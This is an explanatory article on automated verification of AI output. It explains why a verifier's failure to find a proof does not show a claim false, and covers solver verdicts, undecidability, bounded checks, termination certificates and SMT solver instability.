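# Telling false claims from unproven ones when AI output is checked automatically

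## What a verifier's answer can mean

Automated verification of AI output means running a program, called a verifier, to check whether an AI system's output is correct. The output may be the answer to a maths problem, one step in a longer argument, a piece of code, or a sentence telling an employee what the company's leave policy allows. The verifier may be a theorem prover, a test suite, a script that compares answers, or a second AI model acting as judge. Developers use verifiers to score models, reward them during training, and keep bad answers from reaching users.

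A verifier that finds a proof has established the formal statement it was given, but a failed search shows much less. The output may be false, it may be true but hard to prove, the available facts may leave it open, or the translation into logic may contain an error. All four cases can produce the same message, so a pipeline that treats that message as "wrong" will discard correct work.

### From output to action

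A commercial product shows the stages in order. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. In one example, a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot's output is a reply that the employee is eligible.

Language models first sort the exchange into premises, which the check takes as given (full-time, 18 months), and claims, which it has to test (eligible). They then formalise both, rewriting them in a logical language as isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18 and eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The system already holds the company's policy as a rule in the same language: if an employee is full-time and has more than 12 months' service, the employee is eligible. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical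 formula over numbers and similar data can be true, then searches for a case in which the rule and premises hold but the claim is false. No such case exists, so the verdict is VALID, and AWS's recommended action is to show the answer to the user. Other pipelines carry out the stages differently (a test suite searches by running the code), but they follow much the same order: output, claims, formalisation, search, verdict, action.

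The solver is sound, meaning it never reports a proof of something that does not follow. That guarantee does not cover errors made in translating a claim into the formula the solver checks. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper on checking such translations, calls the guarantee "powerful but conditional" and gives the example of a formula in which a less-than sign has replaced a greater-than sign. The solver returns the same verdict for the right formula and the wrong one, and each verdict is correct for the formula it was given.

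### Three relations and their certificates

If the translation is right and the premises do not contradict one another, exactly one of three relations holds between the premises and the claim. The premises entail the claim if the claim is true in every situation where all the premises are true. They contradict the claim if it is false in every such situation. The claim is underdetermined if it is true in some of these situations and false in others.

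Each relation has its own certificate, a piece of evidence that a person or a second program can check without repeating the search. Sutcliffe, in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, which sets out a vocabulary for the results of theorem provers, calls the relations Theorem, CounterTheorem and NoConsequence. The certificate for Theorem is a proof of the claim, and for CounterTheorem a proof of its negation. NoConsequence takes a pair of scenarios that both satisfy the premises, one with the claim true and one with it false. The parental-leave rule can produce all of these:

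| Premises, besides the rule | Claim | Relation | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Entailed | Proof from the rule |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Contradicted | Proof that the employee is eligible |
| Full-time, service not stated | Eligible | Underdetermined | 18 months and eligible; 6 months and not eligible |
| Full-time, 6 months | Eligible | Underdetermined | 6 months and eligible; 6 months and not eligible |

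For an underdetermined claim, AWS's service reports SATISFIABLE and returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. If an employee has not stated their length of service, comparing the two scenarios shows that this fact is missing, and the chatbot can ask for it.

In the last row, the policy doesn't contradict the claim, although anyone reading it would take six months to be too short. The rule gives one condition under which employees are eligible, and as written, it leaves open whether an employee with six months' service could qualify on other grounds. The policy would contradict the claim if it contained the words "only if".

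The scheme fails if the premises contradict one another. No situation makes them all true, so they entail every claim and its negation. AWS returns a separate finding, IMPOSSIBLE, for such inputs (e.g. "I'm full-time and also part-time").

A scenario in which the premises hold but the claim fails shows only that the premises do not entail the claim. They may still contradict it or leave it open. Sutcliffe recommends that in practical use a prover working on a conjecture report either Theorem or CounterSatisfiable, and CounterSatisfiable means only that at least one such scenario exists. A prover's "no" can therefore mean that the claim does not follow from the premises, though a reader may take it to mean that the claim is false. A claim about all natural numbers is different because it concerns one fixed system of numbers, so a single number for which it fails makes it false.

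### Two claims and one timeout

The claim "n squared plus n plus 41 is prime for every natural number n" is false. The forty values from n = 0 to n = 39, which run 41, 43, 47, 53 and so on up to 1601, are all prime. But at n = 40 the value is 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681, which is not prime. This is a counterexample, a specific case in which the claim fails. Because the claim covers every n, the counterexample also proves its negation.

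Euler did not make the false claim about his formula. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) recounts that he wrote only that the first forty terms are all prime, which is correct. The paper also lists the fourteen failures between n = 40 and n = 100. A tester who picked n at random from 0 to 100 would therefore find a failure about once in seven tries, while a tester who started at 0 and worked upwards would find none in the first forty.

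By contrast, the claim "n squared plus n is even for every natural number n" is true. The expression equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even.

Suppose a weak prover can only test a claim by substituting 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its time limit allows forty values. Both claims hold for all forty, so it finds no counterexample. It has no proof either, since no finite list of cases covers every natural number, and it outputs "timeout" for both. With time for one more value, it would refute the claim about primes. No amount of extra time would let it prove the claim about even numbers, because that takes a line of algebra.

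"Undecided" is therefore a state of the search. The laws of arithmetic contradicted one claim and entailed the other before the prover started, and they still do after it stops. Sutcliffe accordingly keeps outcomes such as Timeout, MemoryOut and GaveUp in a separate list of "no-success" values, along with values for a search that is still running or has yet to begin. A similar line runs through AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, the reference page for the leave-policy service. The finding "satisfiable" means that the claim can be true or false depending on further assumptions, and it will stand however long the solver runs, until somebody changes the premises. The finding "tooComplex" means that the input held too much to process within the service's time limits, so a shorter input might well get an answer. (More time does not always help. No verifier can decide every statement of arithmetic.)

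A pipeline can report that a claim is false only if it checks for refutations separately. *Eureka* (2026), a design for AI systems that do scientific research, has one checker for proofs and another for refutations. A claim passes if the first accepts a certificate, fails only if the second accepts one, and is otherwise inconclusive. The inconclusive claims include both those the premises leave open and those for which the search did not finish, and only the pair of scenarios can distinguish the two.

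*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies the same discipline to computer programs. To refute a program, the system negates the specification (the formal statement of what the program should do), has a language model propose an input that violates the specification, and then proves the negated statement for such inputs. A second version uses a bounded model checker, a tool that explores a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of loop steps. A run that violates the specification counts as a refutation. Every other outcome counts as no verdict, even a search that finds no violation, as with the forty primes.

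### How much a failed search is worth

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of probability. If a formal statement is true, the prover finds a proof with some probability p, which depends on the statement and the prover. If the statement is false, the probability is zero, because the proof checker rejects any faulty proof. An attempt therefore fails with probability 1 − p if the statement is true and probability 1 if it is false, and someone who does not know p cannot tell the two cases apart.

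If we can estimate p, the chance that the prover proves a true statement, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a failure counts against a statement. If a share t of such statements are true, the chance that an unproven one is true is t(1 − p) / (t(1 − p) + 1 − t). Suppose 80% are true. If the prover succeeds on 95% of the true ones, an unproven statement has a 17% chance of being true, so failure is fairly strong evidence against it. If the prover succeeds on only 30%, the chance is still 74%, only slightly below the 80% before the search.

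The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the second kind of prover is realistic. Researchers experienced in theorem proving wrote and cross-reviewed specifications for all 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Language models then tried to prove, in the proof assistant Rocq, that each specification accepts input-output pairs known to be correct. With up to three attempts per proof, the best of the six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, succeeded on the first pair for 124 specifications and on all the pairs for only 50. Treating every failed proof as a sign of a faulty specification would mean rejecting the other 114. A few of those may be faulty, since the researchers do not claim their specifications are beyond doubt, but it is hard to believe that experts got two thirds of them wrong. Newer models would presumably prove more of them.

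### Where "not proved" does mean "false"

Treating a claim as false because no proof of it was found has respectable precedents in two rules from the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) describes the closed-world assumption, under which a simple positive fact is taken to be false if the database yields no proof of it. In Reiter's airline example, the database lists every flight and the cities it connects, so if no entry has Air Canada flight 103 going from Vancouver to Toulouse, the flight does not make that trip. The alternative is to store the negative facts as well, but these quickly become numerous. Reiter's toy database of four teachers and three students uses four entries to record who teaches whom, and would need eight more to record who does not.

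All this depends on the list being complete. The rule, Reiter wrote, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether a certain teacher taught a certain student, the missing entry would not show that the teacher didn't. The rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records that a flight leaves from gate 1 or gate 2, without recording which. Neither gate can be proven from the database, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in consistent databases made up of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive conclusion.

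Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, gave a related rule for databases of facts and if-then clauses, which infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The rule is justified because the clauses are meant to be exhaustive, so each "if" means "if and only if". If the company intends the leave policy's rule about full-time employees with more than 12 months' service to be the only route to eligibility, then an employee with six months' service is not eligible, and the claim that was underdetermined is now contradicted. Adding a second rule to the policy, or a new flight to the timetable, can overturn conclusions like this, whereas a proof in ordinary logic remains valid however many premises are added.

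Neither rule covers a timeout. Clark's condition is that every possible proof fails, so the search must finish. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section on these rules, describes a program whose only rule is "p if p". To prove p, the procedure must first prove p, so it runs forever. It should not conclude that p is false, because "p if and only if p" gives no information about p.

A prover working on mathematics or code usually lacks a complete list of truths like the airline's timetable. It has found only some of the theorems, and its search often stops only because time has run out. Applying the database rule, which treats anything unproven as false, then leads to a contradiction. The weak prover checks only forty values of n, so it proves neither "n squared plus n is even for every n" nor "n squared plus n is odd for some n". The rule would make both statements false, but one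 of them must be true.

### Names for the mistakes

Suppose a chatbot asserts both number claims and the weak prover checks them. A pipeline that treats "timeout" as "false" rejects both claims. It is right to reject the claim about primes, but only by luck. Rejecting the claim about even numbers is a false rejection, which means the verifier turns down a correct output. Many papers call this a false negative. A pipeline that treats "no counterexample found" as "true" makes the opposite mistake and accepts the claim about primes. This is a false acceptance, or in many papers a false positive, which means the verifier lets a wrong output through.

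Abstention means declining to give a verdict of true or false. Coverage is the share of outputs on which the verifier gives one. The weak prover would avoid every error if it abstained on both claims, but its coverage would be zero. Real systems let their operators balance coverage against accuracy. AWS, for instance, has several language models translate each input independently and lets the customer set how many must agree. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 gives more findings but raises the risk that some rest on a bad translation.

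After an abstention, the pipeline still has to decide what to do with the output. A pipeline that fails closed blocks the output if the check breaks or does not finish, while one that fails open lets it through. Which is better depends on whether wrongly blocking an output or wrongly releasing one would do more harm. Failing closed keeps the claim about even numbers from the user, as a verdict of "false" would, but the claim is still recorded as "undecided", so the pipeline can release it later if a better prover proves it.

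## What no verifier can always decide

A better prover would settle many undecided claims, including the one about even numbers, but some would remain undecided however good the engineering, because for certain kinds of claim no algorithm gives the right answer every time. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no method can tell whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and a statement is valid if it is true in every situation, whatever its other words stand for. The mathematician David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for such a method in 1928. Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem could be solved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts.

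### Listing without deciding

Given enough time, a program can confirm any valid first-order statement, because every such statement has a proof, and a proof is a finite string of symbols that a machine can check. The program goes through all strings in order of length, picks out the correct proofs, and prints the statement that each one proves. To test a particular statement, it runs until that statement appears. If the statement isn't valid, it never appears, and the program runs forever.

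Logicians call a set like this semidecidable, meaning that a program can confirm every member but may never stop on a non-member. A set is decidable if some program always stops with a correct yes or no. Entailment from a finite list of premises is also semidecidable, because the premises entail a claim exactly when "if the premises, then the claim" is valid.

Turing reached his result through a question about programs: does a given program, run on a given input, ever stop? This halting problem is semidecidable, as Bruda (2020) notes in a set of lecture slides, since one can run the program and wait. The argument that it is not decidable takes four steps:

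1. Suppose somebody has written a checker H that takes the text of any program and any input, always stops, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input.
2. Use H to write a new program D. D takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out whether P halts on its own text.
3. If H reports "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H reports "does not halt", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever. If H reports that D does not halt, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

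The argument doesn't depend on how H works or how fast it runs, so it applies to a language model acting as judge as much as to a solver. Turing extended the result to logic by writing, for each machine, a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a certain symbol. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints that symbol, so no such method can exist.

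According to course slides from Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2026), no machine can even list all the cases that run forever. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by watching that list and the list of halting cases until the case in question appeared on one of them.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from halting to program behaviour more generally. It states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

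No checker can decide for every function whether the claim "This function returns the largest element of a list" is true. Given any program P and input x, one can write a function that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then returns the largest element. This function is correct if and only if P halts on x, so a checker that always judged such functions correctly would solve the halting problem. A verifier may still decide the claim for most of the programs that people actually write.

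### Searching for a proof and a refutation in turn

A pipeline can look for a proof of the claim and a proof of its negation at the same time. In its simplest form, the algorithm puts all finite strings of symbols in order and then does this:

1. Take the next string.
2. If it is a proof of the claim from the premises, report "proved" and stop.
3. If it is a proof of the claim's negation from the premises, report "refuted" and stop.
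4. Otherwise go back to step 1.

If the premises are consistent, the algorithm always halts on claims that they entail or contradict. It never halts on an underdetermined claim. In the leave policy example, where the employee's length of service is unknown, it would run forever, although anyone can show that the claim is open by writing down one scenario in which it is true and another in which it is false.

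A third search, for such pairs of scenarios, would handle this case. But some sets of statements hold only in infinite scenarios, which a search through finite ones would miss. For example, no finite set of events can satisfy "every event has a later one" if no event is later than itself and, whenever A is later than B and B is later than C, A is later than C. A better third search could handle some infinite scenarios, but it could not catch every underdetermined claim, because the three searches together would then decide first-order logic, which no algorithm can do.

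A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has some statement that it can neither prove nor refute. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*), and such a statement is called independent of the system. A pipeline that tries to prove both an independent claim and its negation will run both searches forever, whatever prover it uses, as long as the axioms stay the same.

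A statement is independent only relative to a particular system, so changing the axioms can make it provable or refutable. Adding the statement itself as an axiom makes it provable in one line, but gives nobody a reason to believe it. The enlarged system then has independent statements of its own. Even the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for ordinary mathematics, leave some truths of arithmetic unprovable.

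The halting problem shows why. If a system proved only true statements and settled every statement of the form "program P halts on input x", the alternating search would stop on all of them and so solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So for any system that proves only true statements, some program runs forever on some input although the system cannot prove that it does.

### Why a time limit cannot tell slow from never

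No program can compute a time limit for each first-order statement that is always long enough for the search to find a proof if one exists. If a program could, it could search for that long and report "not valid" if it had found nothing. This would decide first-order logic, which no program can do. The time needed to prove the hardest valid statements of a given length therefore grows faster than any function that a program can compute.

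When a program searches for a solution to an equation and finds none, a solution may still exist. For example, a program that tries small whole numbers, positive or negative, finds no solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 41 or to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution for 42 in 2019, in which each of the three numbers has 17 digits. There is no solution for 41, because every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three such remainders add up to a number that leaves 5, as 41 does.

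### What a single case can settle

Each claim about cubes is a "there exists" claim, so one checked solution proves it, but no number of failed attempts refutes it. The reverse is true of a "for all" claim, which a single counterexample refutes, as n = 40 did for the claim about primes. If a machine can check each case in finite time, searching the cases will eventually refute every false "for all" claim and prove every true "there exists" claim.

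If a "for all" claim of this kind is independent of the axioms of arithmetic, it must be true, because a false one would have a counterexample that the axioms are strong enough to verify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this argument to show that Gödel's own unprovable sentence is true. A pipeline can't apply the argument by waiting, because a search that is still running doesn't show that no counterexample exists.

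Some claims combine both forms. "This program stops on every input" means that for every input there exists a step at which the program stops. A single input on which it runs forever would refute the claim, but running the program on that input may never reveal that it won't stop. A run that returns to an earlier state will loop forever, but some endless runs never repeat a state. No finite number of runs can cover every input. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Termination Proving*, point out that a machine can list neither the programs that always terminate nor the ones that don't. The problem is therefore harder than deciding whether a program halts on one input, where a machine can at least list the cases that halt.

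A prover may also return a countermodel, a scenario in which the axioms hold and the claim fails. In arithmetic, this is weaker than a counterexample. Robinson arithmetic, for example, has seven axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. The claim that no number is its own successor is plainly true of 0, 1, 2 and so on. But if we add one extra object, ∞, that is its own successor, and choose suitable rules for sums and products involving ∞, all seven axioms still hold and the claim fails. This countermodel proves that the claim does not follow from the axioms, but it gives no reason to doubt the claim about ordinary numbers.

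The usual fix is to add induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. Induction proves the claim about successors and so excludes this countermodel. But no formal system that Gödel's theorem covers can exclude every model that differs from the ordinary numbers. Each such system has an independent statement that is true in some of its models and false in others, so at least one of those models is not the ordinary numbers.

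### Languages in which every claim has an answer

A pipeline can avoid undecidability by restricting what its formal statements may express. The price is often a very long worst-case running time.

| Language | Example of a claim | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propositional logic: yes-or-no facts joined by "and", "or" and "not" | If A and B, then A | Yes | Exponential with known methods; a truth table for n facts has 2ⁿ rows |
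| Linear integer arithmetic: whole numbers with addition and comparison | Every whole number is k + k or k + k + 1 for some k | Yes | At least doubly exponential in the length of the statement |
| Real polynomial arithmetic: real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison | x² + 1 > 0 for every real x | Yes | Doubly exponential in the number of variables, for the standard method |
| Integer polynomial equations | Some whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 | No; a machine can list only the solvable ones | No computable limit |

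Doubly exponential growth is growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. These are worst cases, and solvers often do far better on the formulas people give them. Deciding only whether suitable whole numbers exist, without mixing "for all" and "there exists", also takes less computation than deciding linear integer arithmetic in general.

Polynomial equations are easier to decide over the real numbers than over the whole numbers, even though there are more real numbers. The standard method for real numbers divides the space of possible values into finitely many regions, in each of which every polynomial involved keeps the same sign, and then tests one point per region. This doesn't work for whole numbers, because a region where the equation holds may or may not contain a whole-number point. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof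 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

The leave policy's rule combines yes-or-no facts with a comparison between a whole number and 12, so a solver can in principle decide whether any claim in the same language follows from it. If a check of such a rule runs out of time, the question is still decidable but needs more computation than the time limit allowed. That guarantee would not hold for a policy that multiplied two unknown whole numbers together.

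### What a bounded check establishes

A bounded check covers every case up to some limit, such as all inputs below a certain size or all runs in which a loop repeats at most k times. If it finds no violation, it has proved that there is none within the limit, but there may still be one beyond it. Proving the full claim requires a separate argument that no violation lies beyond the limit, such as a proof that the loop never repeats more than k times.

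In principle, halting can be decided on any actual machine, because a real computer has only finitely many possible states. A program that runs by itself for more steps than there are states must have repeated one, and will loop forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power 8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and nobody can run a check that long.

Practical limits are far smaller, and what they miss varies with the code. Vanegue and colleagues built Pulse∞, a tool that looks for infinite loops and recursion. It follows each loop for up to k repetitions. On their test programs, k = 3 found 14 of the 15 bugs that k = 20 found. On OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the tool raised 12 alerts at k = 3, 21 at k = 10 and 27 at k = 20, while the running time rose from 86 to 157 seconds. Across more than 100 million lines of code, it found over 30 previously unknown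 bugs and raised 203 false alarms.

### Program termination in practice

Termination is a good test of verifiers because both answers can come with certificates. To prove that a program stops, one usually gives a measure, or ranking function, which is a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give the example of a function that takes integers x and y, stops if x is negative, and otherwise calls itself with x + y and y − 1. Starting from x = 2 and y = 1, x goes to 3, 3, 2, 0 and −3, so x can't be the measure because it doesn't fall at every call. But (y + 1)² + 2x falls by exactly 1 at each call and is a non-negative integer whenever the function calls itself, so the function stops on every input.

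Proving that a program can run forever takes a different kind of certificate, since nobody can write out an infinite run. Sometimes a repeated state is enough. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) gives a loop that swaps i and j if i is smaller, sets j to i if i is larger, and lowers i by 1 if they are equal. From (i, j) = (4, 5), it goes to (5, 4), then (5, 5), then back to (4, 5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this loop wrong by treating i as always decreasing.

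A loop that adds 1 to y for as long as x = 1 never repeats a state, because y keeps growing, but x stays equal to 1. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) defines the general certificate that a program can run forever, called a recurrent set. This is a non-empty set of states in which the program can step from every state to a state in the set. If the program can start in such a set, it can stay there forever.

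Every non-terminating program has a recurrent set, and every deterministic terminating program has a ranking function. Their existence does not make termination decidable, because a verifier also needs a proof that the set or function has the required property. Some terminating programs have no certificate that a machine can check. If every terminating program had one, a machine could list them all by going through the certificates, and no machine can do that.

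Sultan and colleagues tested how well language models supply both the verdict and the certificate. They used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a software verification competition. About two thirds of the programs terminate on every input. A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If it answered "does not terminate", it had to describe the infinite run as a graph with a cycle. UAutomizer, an established verification tool, then checked the graph. A model that answered "terminates" did not have to give a proof.

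The competition deducts far more points for wrong answers than it awards for correct ones. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so giving that answer raises the expected score only if it is right more than 94% of the time. Wrongly reporting non-termination loses 16 points. Correctly reporting it earns 1 point with a valid witness and nothing without one, the same as answering "unknown".

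Each model did best when the researchers took ten of its answers and recorded "unknown" unless the definite ones all agreed. GPT-5 then scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, out of a possible 4,079. The competition's winner, PROTON, had scored 3,685, and UAutomizer had scored 3,334. Abstaining helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-32B rose from 225 points to 2,895, while its share of "unknown" results rose from 2% to 23%.

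The witnesses were much worse than the verdicts. Of GPT-5's correct reports of non-termination, only 41.4% came with a witness that passed the check. In one example, a loop raises a negative number i by 1 at each turn, except that it leaves i alone at −5. The loop runs forever from any starting value of −5 or below. A model called CWM gave exactly this condition in one test, but when asked for a graph it drew a cycle in which i keeps rising, which cannot go on forever. Rejecting that witness was right, but concluding that the program terminates would have been wrong. (Using one checker, where the competition uses several, may also have made the test stricter.)

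Medley and Manolios required proofs of termination instead. In their system, a language model proposes a measure, and the theorem prover ACL2s tries to prove that the measure decreases. A failed proof may mean that the measure is wrong or that the prover could not verify a good one, so the system searches for a counterexample to the measure. It sends the model the counterexample if it finds one, and otherwise the prover's diagnosis of the failed proof.

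In the best version, ACL2s split each function into its separate loops, the model supplied measures for the loops, and ACL2s assembled the full proof. On artificial problems made by combining known functions, with thirty minutes for each, this solved 39% more than the model alone and over three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis. The algorithm returns "false" if time runs out. Every function in the test terminates, so each "false" meant only that the system had not found a proof.

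*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RAINFALL, a system that reports "Unknown" in that situation. RAINFALL has a model write a ranking function into a C program as a set of assertions, which UAutomizer then checks. It proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating programs. The researchers examined nine of the failures. In five, the check of the proposed function had timed out at 60 seconds, and three of these passed when the limit was raised to 600 seconds. In another three, the proposed function still failed at 600 seconds, but a different model found one that passed within 60. PROTON could prove termination for the remaining three, so existing tools could prove it for all nine programs that RAINFALL had marked "Unknown".

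## Why proof search fails on true claims

A search can miss a proof that is within reach, as RAINFALL's did. The search budget may be too small, or the prover's shortcuts may skip a step the proof needs. The proof may depend on an intermediate fact that nobody has supplied, or on a theorem missing from the formal library. Renaming a variable can also make a proof fail.

### Budgets, shortcuts and missing facts

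Extra time helps up to a point. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models write hints for UAutomizer on 866 C programs from the SV-COMP competition. With hints from GPT-5.2, the system solved 710 programs when given 500 seconds for each, 761 with 1,200 seconds and 763 with 1,800 seconds. The 500-second limit therefore left undecided 53 programs that the system could solve with more time.

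A prover that has ruled out a step it needs won't find the proof, however long it runs. SMT solvers often rule out needed steps when they handle "for all" statements, because they can't try every value. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x, and f(0) > 0. To prove that f(3) is not negative, a solver assumes that f(3) < 0 and looks for a contradiction. Substituting x = 0, 1 and 2 into the rule gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts the assumption.

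The solver finds these values by matching patterns. The premises mention f(0), so it tries x = 0. This produces the new term f(1), so it tries x = 1, and so on. If there were no contradiction to find, it could keep producing terms forever. Verification tools therefore set a depth limit. Terms in the original problem have depth 0, and each new term is one level deeper than the term that triggered it. With a limit of 3, the solver reaches the contradiction, but with a limit of 2, it stops one step short and returns "unknown", however much time it has left. If the limit is raised, the solver may produce so many terms that it times out. *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers* (Leino and Pit-Claudel) identified such loops as a significant cause of unpredictable verification times, which can lead to spurious failures.

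Proofs about programs with loops usually need a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop, so that the prover can reason about all the passes at once. Wei and colleagues give the example of a program that should never end with x = 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but doesn't help, because 700 is positive. The invariant "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" proves the claim, because 700 leaves no remainder.

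Other missing facts need induction, which many automatic provers don't attempt. *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that works on arrays of whole numbers. Each array starts with 0, and every later number is at least 0 and at most one more than the number before it. By induction, no number exceeds its position, counting from 0, so the program can add 1 without going beyond the largest integer the computer can store. If the programmer doesn't state this fact as a lemma, the prover can't show that the addition is safe.

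Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq come with libraries of definitions and theorems. If a proof needs a theorem that the library lacks, someone has to prove that theorem first. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, point out that Lean's library is most mature in mathematics. Its support for software that spans several files, changes stored data or runs several tasks at once is still being developed. A correct program of that kind may have no practical proof until someone adds the missing definitions and theorems.

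### Failures caused by irrelevant changes

An SMT solver may prove a claim, then fail to prove it when its premises are reordered. Researchers call this instability. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured it on 17,043 queries (the formulas that verification tools send to a solver) from six software projects. They made variants of each query by reordering its assertions, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects whether the claim follows, and the expected answer was always "proved".

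Each method produced 60 variants per query, and the solver had 60 seconds for each variant. Zhou and colleagues called a query stable if the solver proved at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. With the newest solver version they tested, 2.6% of the queries (roughly 440) were unstable, and up to 5.0% were in a single project. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable.

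The problem is worse for hard queries. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 shuffled queries on two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5, changing only the order of the assertions. Among queries picked at random, between 0% and 9% were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. Among queries that had already timed out on at least one solver, the range was 1% to 29%. Some queries took up to sixteen minutes in their original order and almost no time in another. (These figures also count large swings in running time, so they are not directly comparable with Mariposa's.)

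Irrelevant context is a major reason proof search fails on true claims. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) attributed 78% of the instability in existing program-verification queries to such context.

Depth limits can also make proof search fail. Suppose we add a second rule to the example about f, saying that f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x) for every x. Because this rule produces many terms, the tool counts each use of it as three levels. The solver can now reach f(2) at depth 2, by using the old rule twice, or at depth 3, by using the new rule once. If the limit is 3, the solver can take the last step to f(3) only if it has recorded f(2) at depth 2. The recorded depth can depend on the order in which the solver explores the problem, so a harmless change can make the solver return "unknown" for a claim it could previously prove.

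Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 so that finding a shorter route to a term lowers the term's recorded depth. They tested the change on 55 queries from Mariposa's benchmark, with 100 versions of each. "Unknown" results fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the 5,500 runs still timed out. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems and not from a fundamental limit. The new result supports this for "unknown" answers, but the timeouts remain unexplained.

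A tool could also rewrite every query into a standard form, so that renaming and reordering made no difference. According to *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024), doing this perfectly is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, but an approximate version made solvers significantly more stable. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small new solver for program verification, still lists instability as a major challenge.

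A pipeline can make some use of instability by retrying a failed proof with new names or a new order, which sometimes works. This is safe because all the variants of a query are logically equivalent, so a proof of any one proves the original claim.

### Using tests to diagnose a failed proof

After a failed proof, a programmer has to decide whether to look for a bug, supply more information or try another prover. Petiot and colleagues built a tool called STADY that uses testing to help with this choice. It works on C programs whose functions have contracts, which state what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. When a prover checks a function that calls another, it uses the called function's contract instead of its code. It treats loops the same way, using their invariants.

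*How Testing Helps to Diagnose Proof Failures* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2018) shows how a failed proof can mislead a programmer. Suppose the contract of a function g guarantees that g raises x by at least 1. Another function, f, only calls g, and its own contract says that it raises x by at least 2. If g's code adds 1, f is wrong because it doesn't meet its contract. If g's code adds 2, f is correct, but the prover can't show it because g's contract is too weak and would also allow an increase of 1. The proof of f fails in both cases. A proof can also fail when the code is right and the contracts are strong enough, because the prover can't finish it.

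STADY tries to tell these cases apart as follows:

1. It turns the contracts and other annotations into checks that run with the program. A test generator then tries to find inputs that make a check fail. If it finds one, the code and specification disagree, though the test doesn't show which of them is wrong. If it explores every path through the program and finds none, it has ruled out a disagreement. If it stops early, it has not.
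2. It replaces a called function or loop with code that can produce any result the contract allows, and generates tests again. In the example, the replacement for g may add only 1, so f fails. STADY then runs the same input on the real code. If the real code fails too, step 1 missed a disagreement. If it passes, the contract is too weak.
3. If both searches explored every path and found nothing, STADY concludes that the prover was not able to finish. If either search was incomplete, it reports "unknown".

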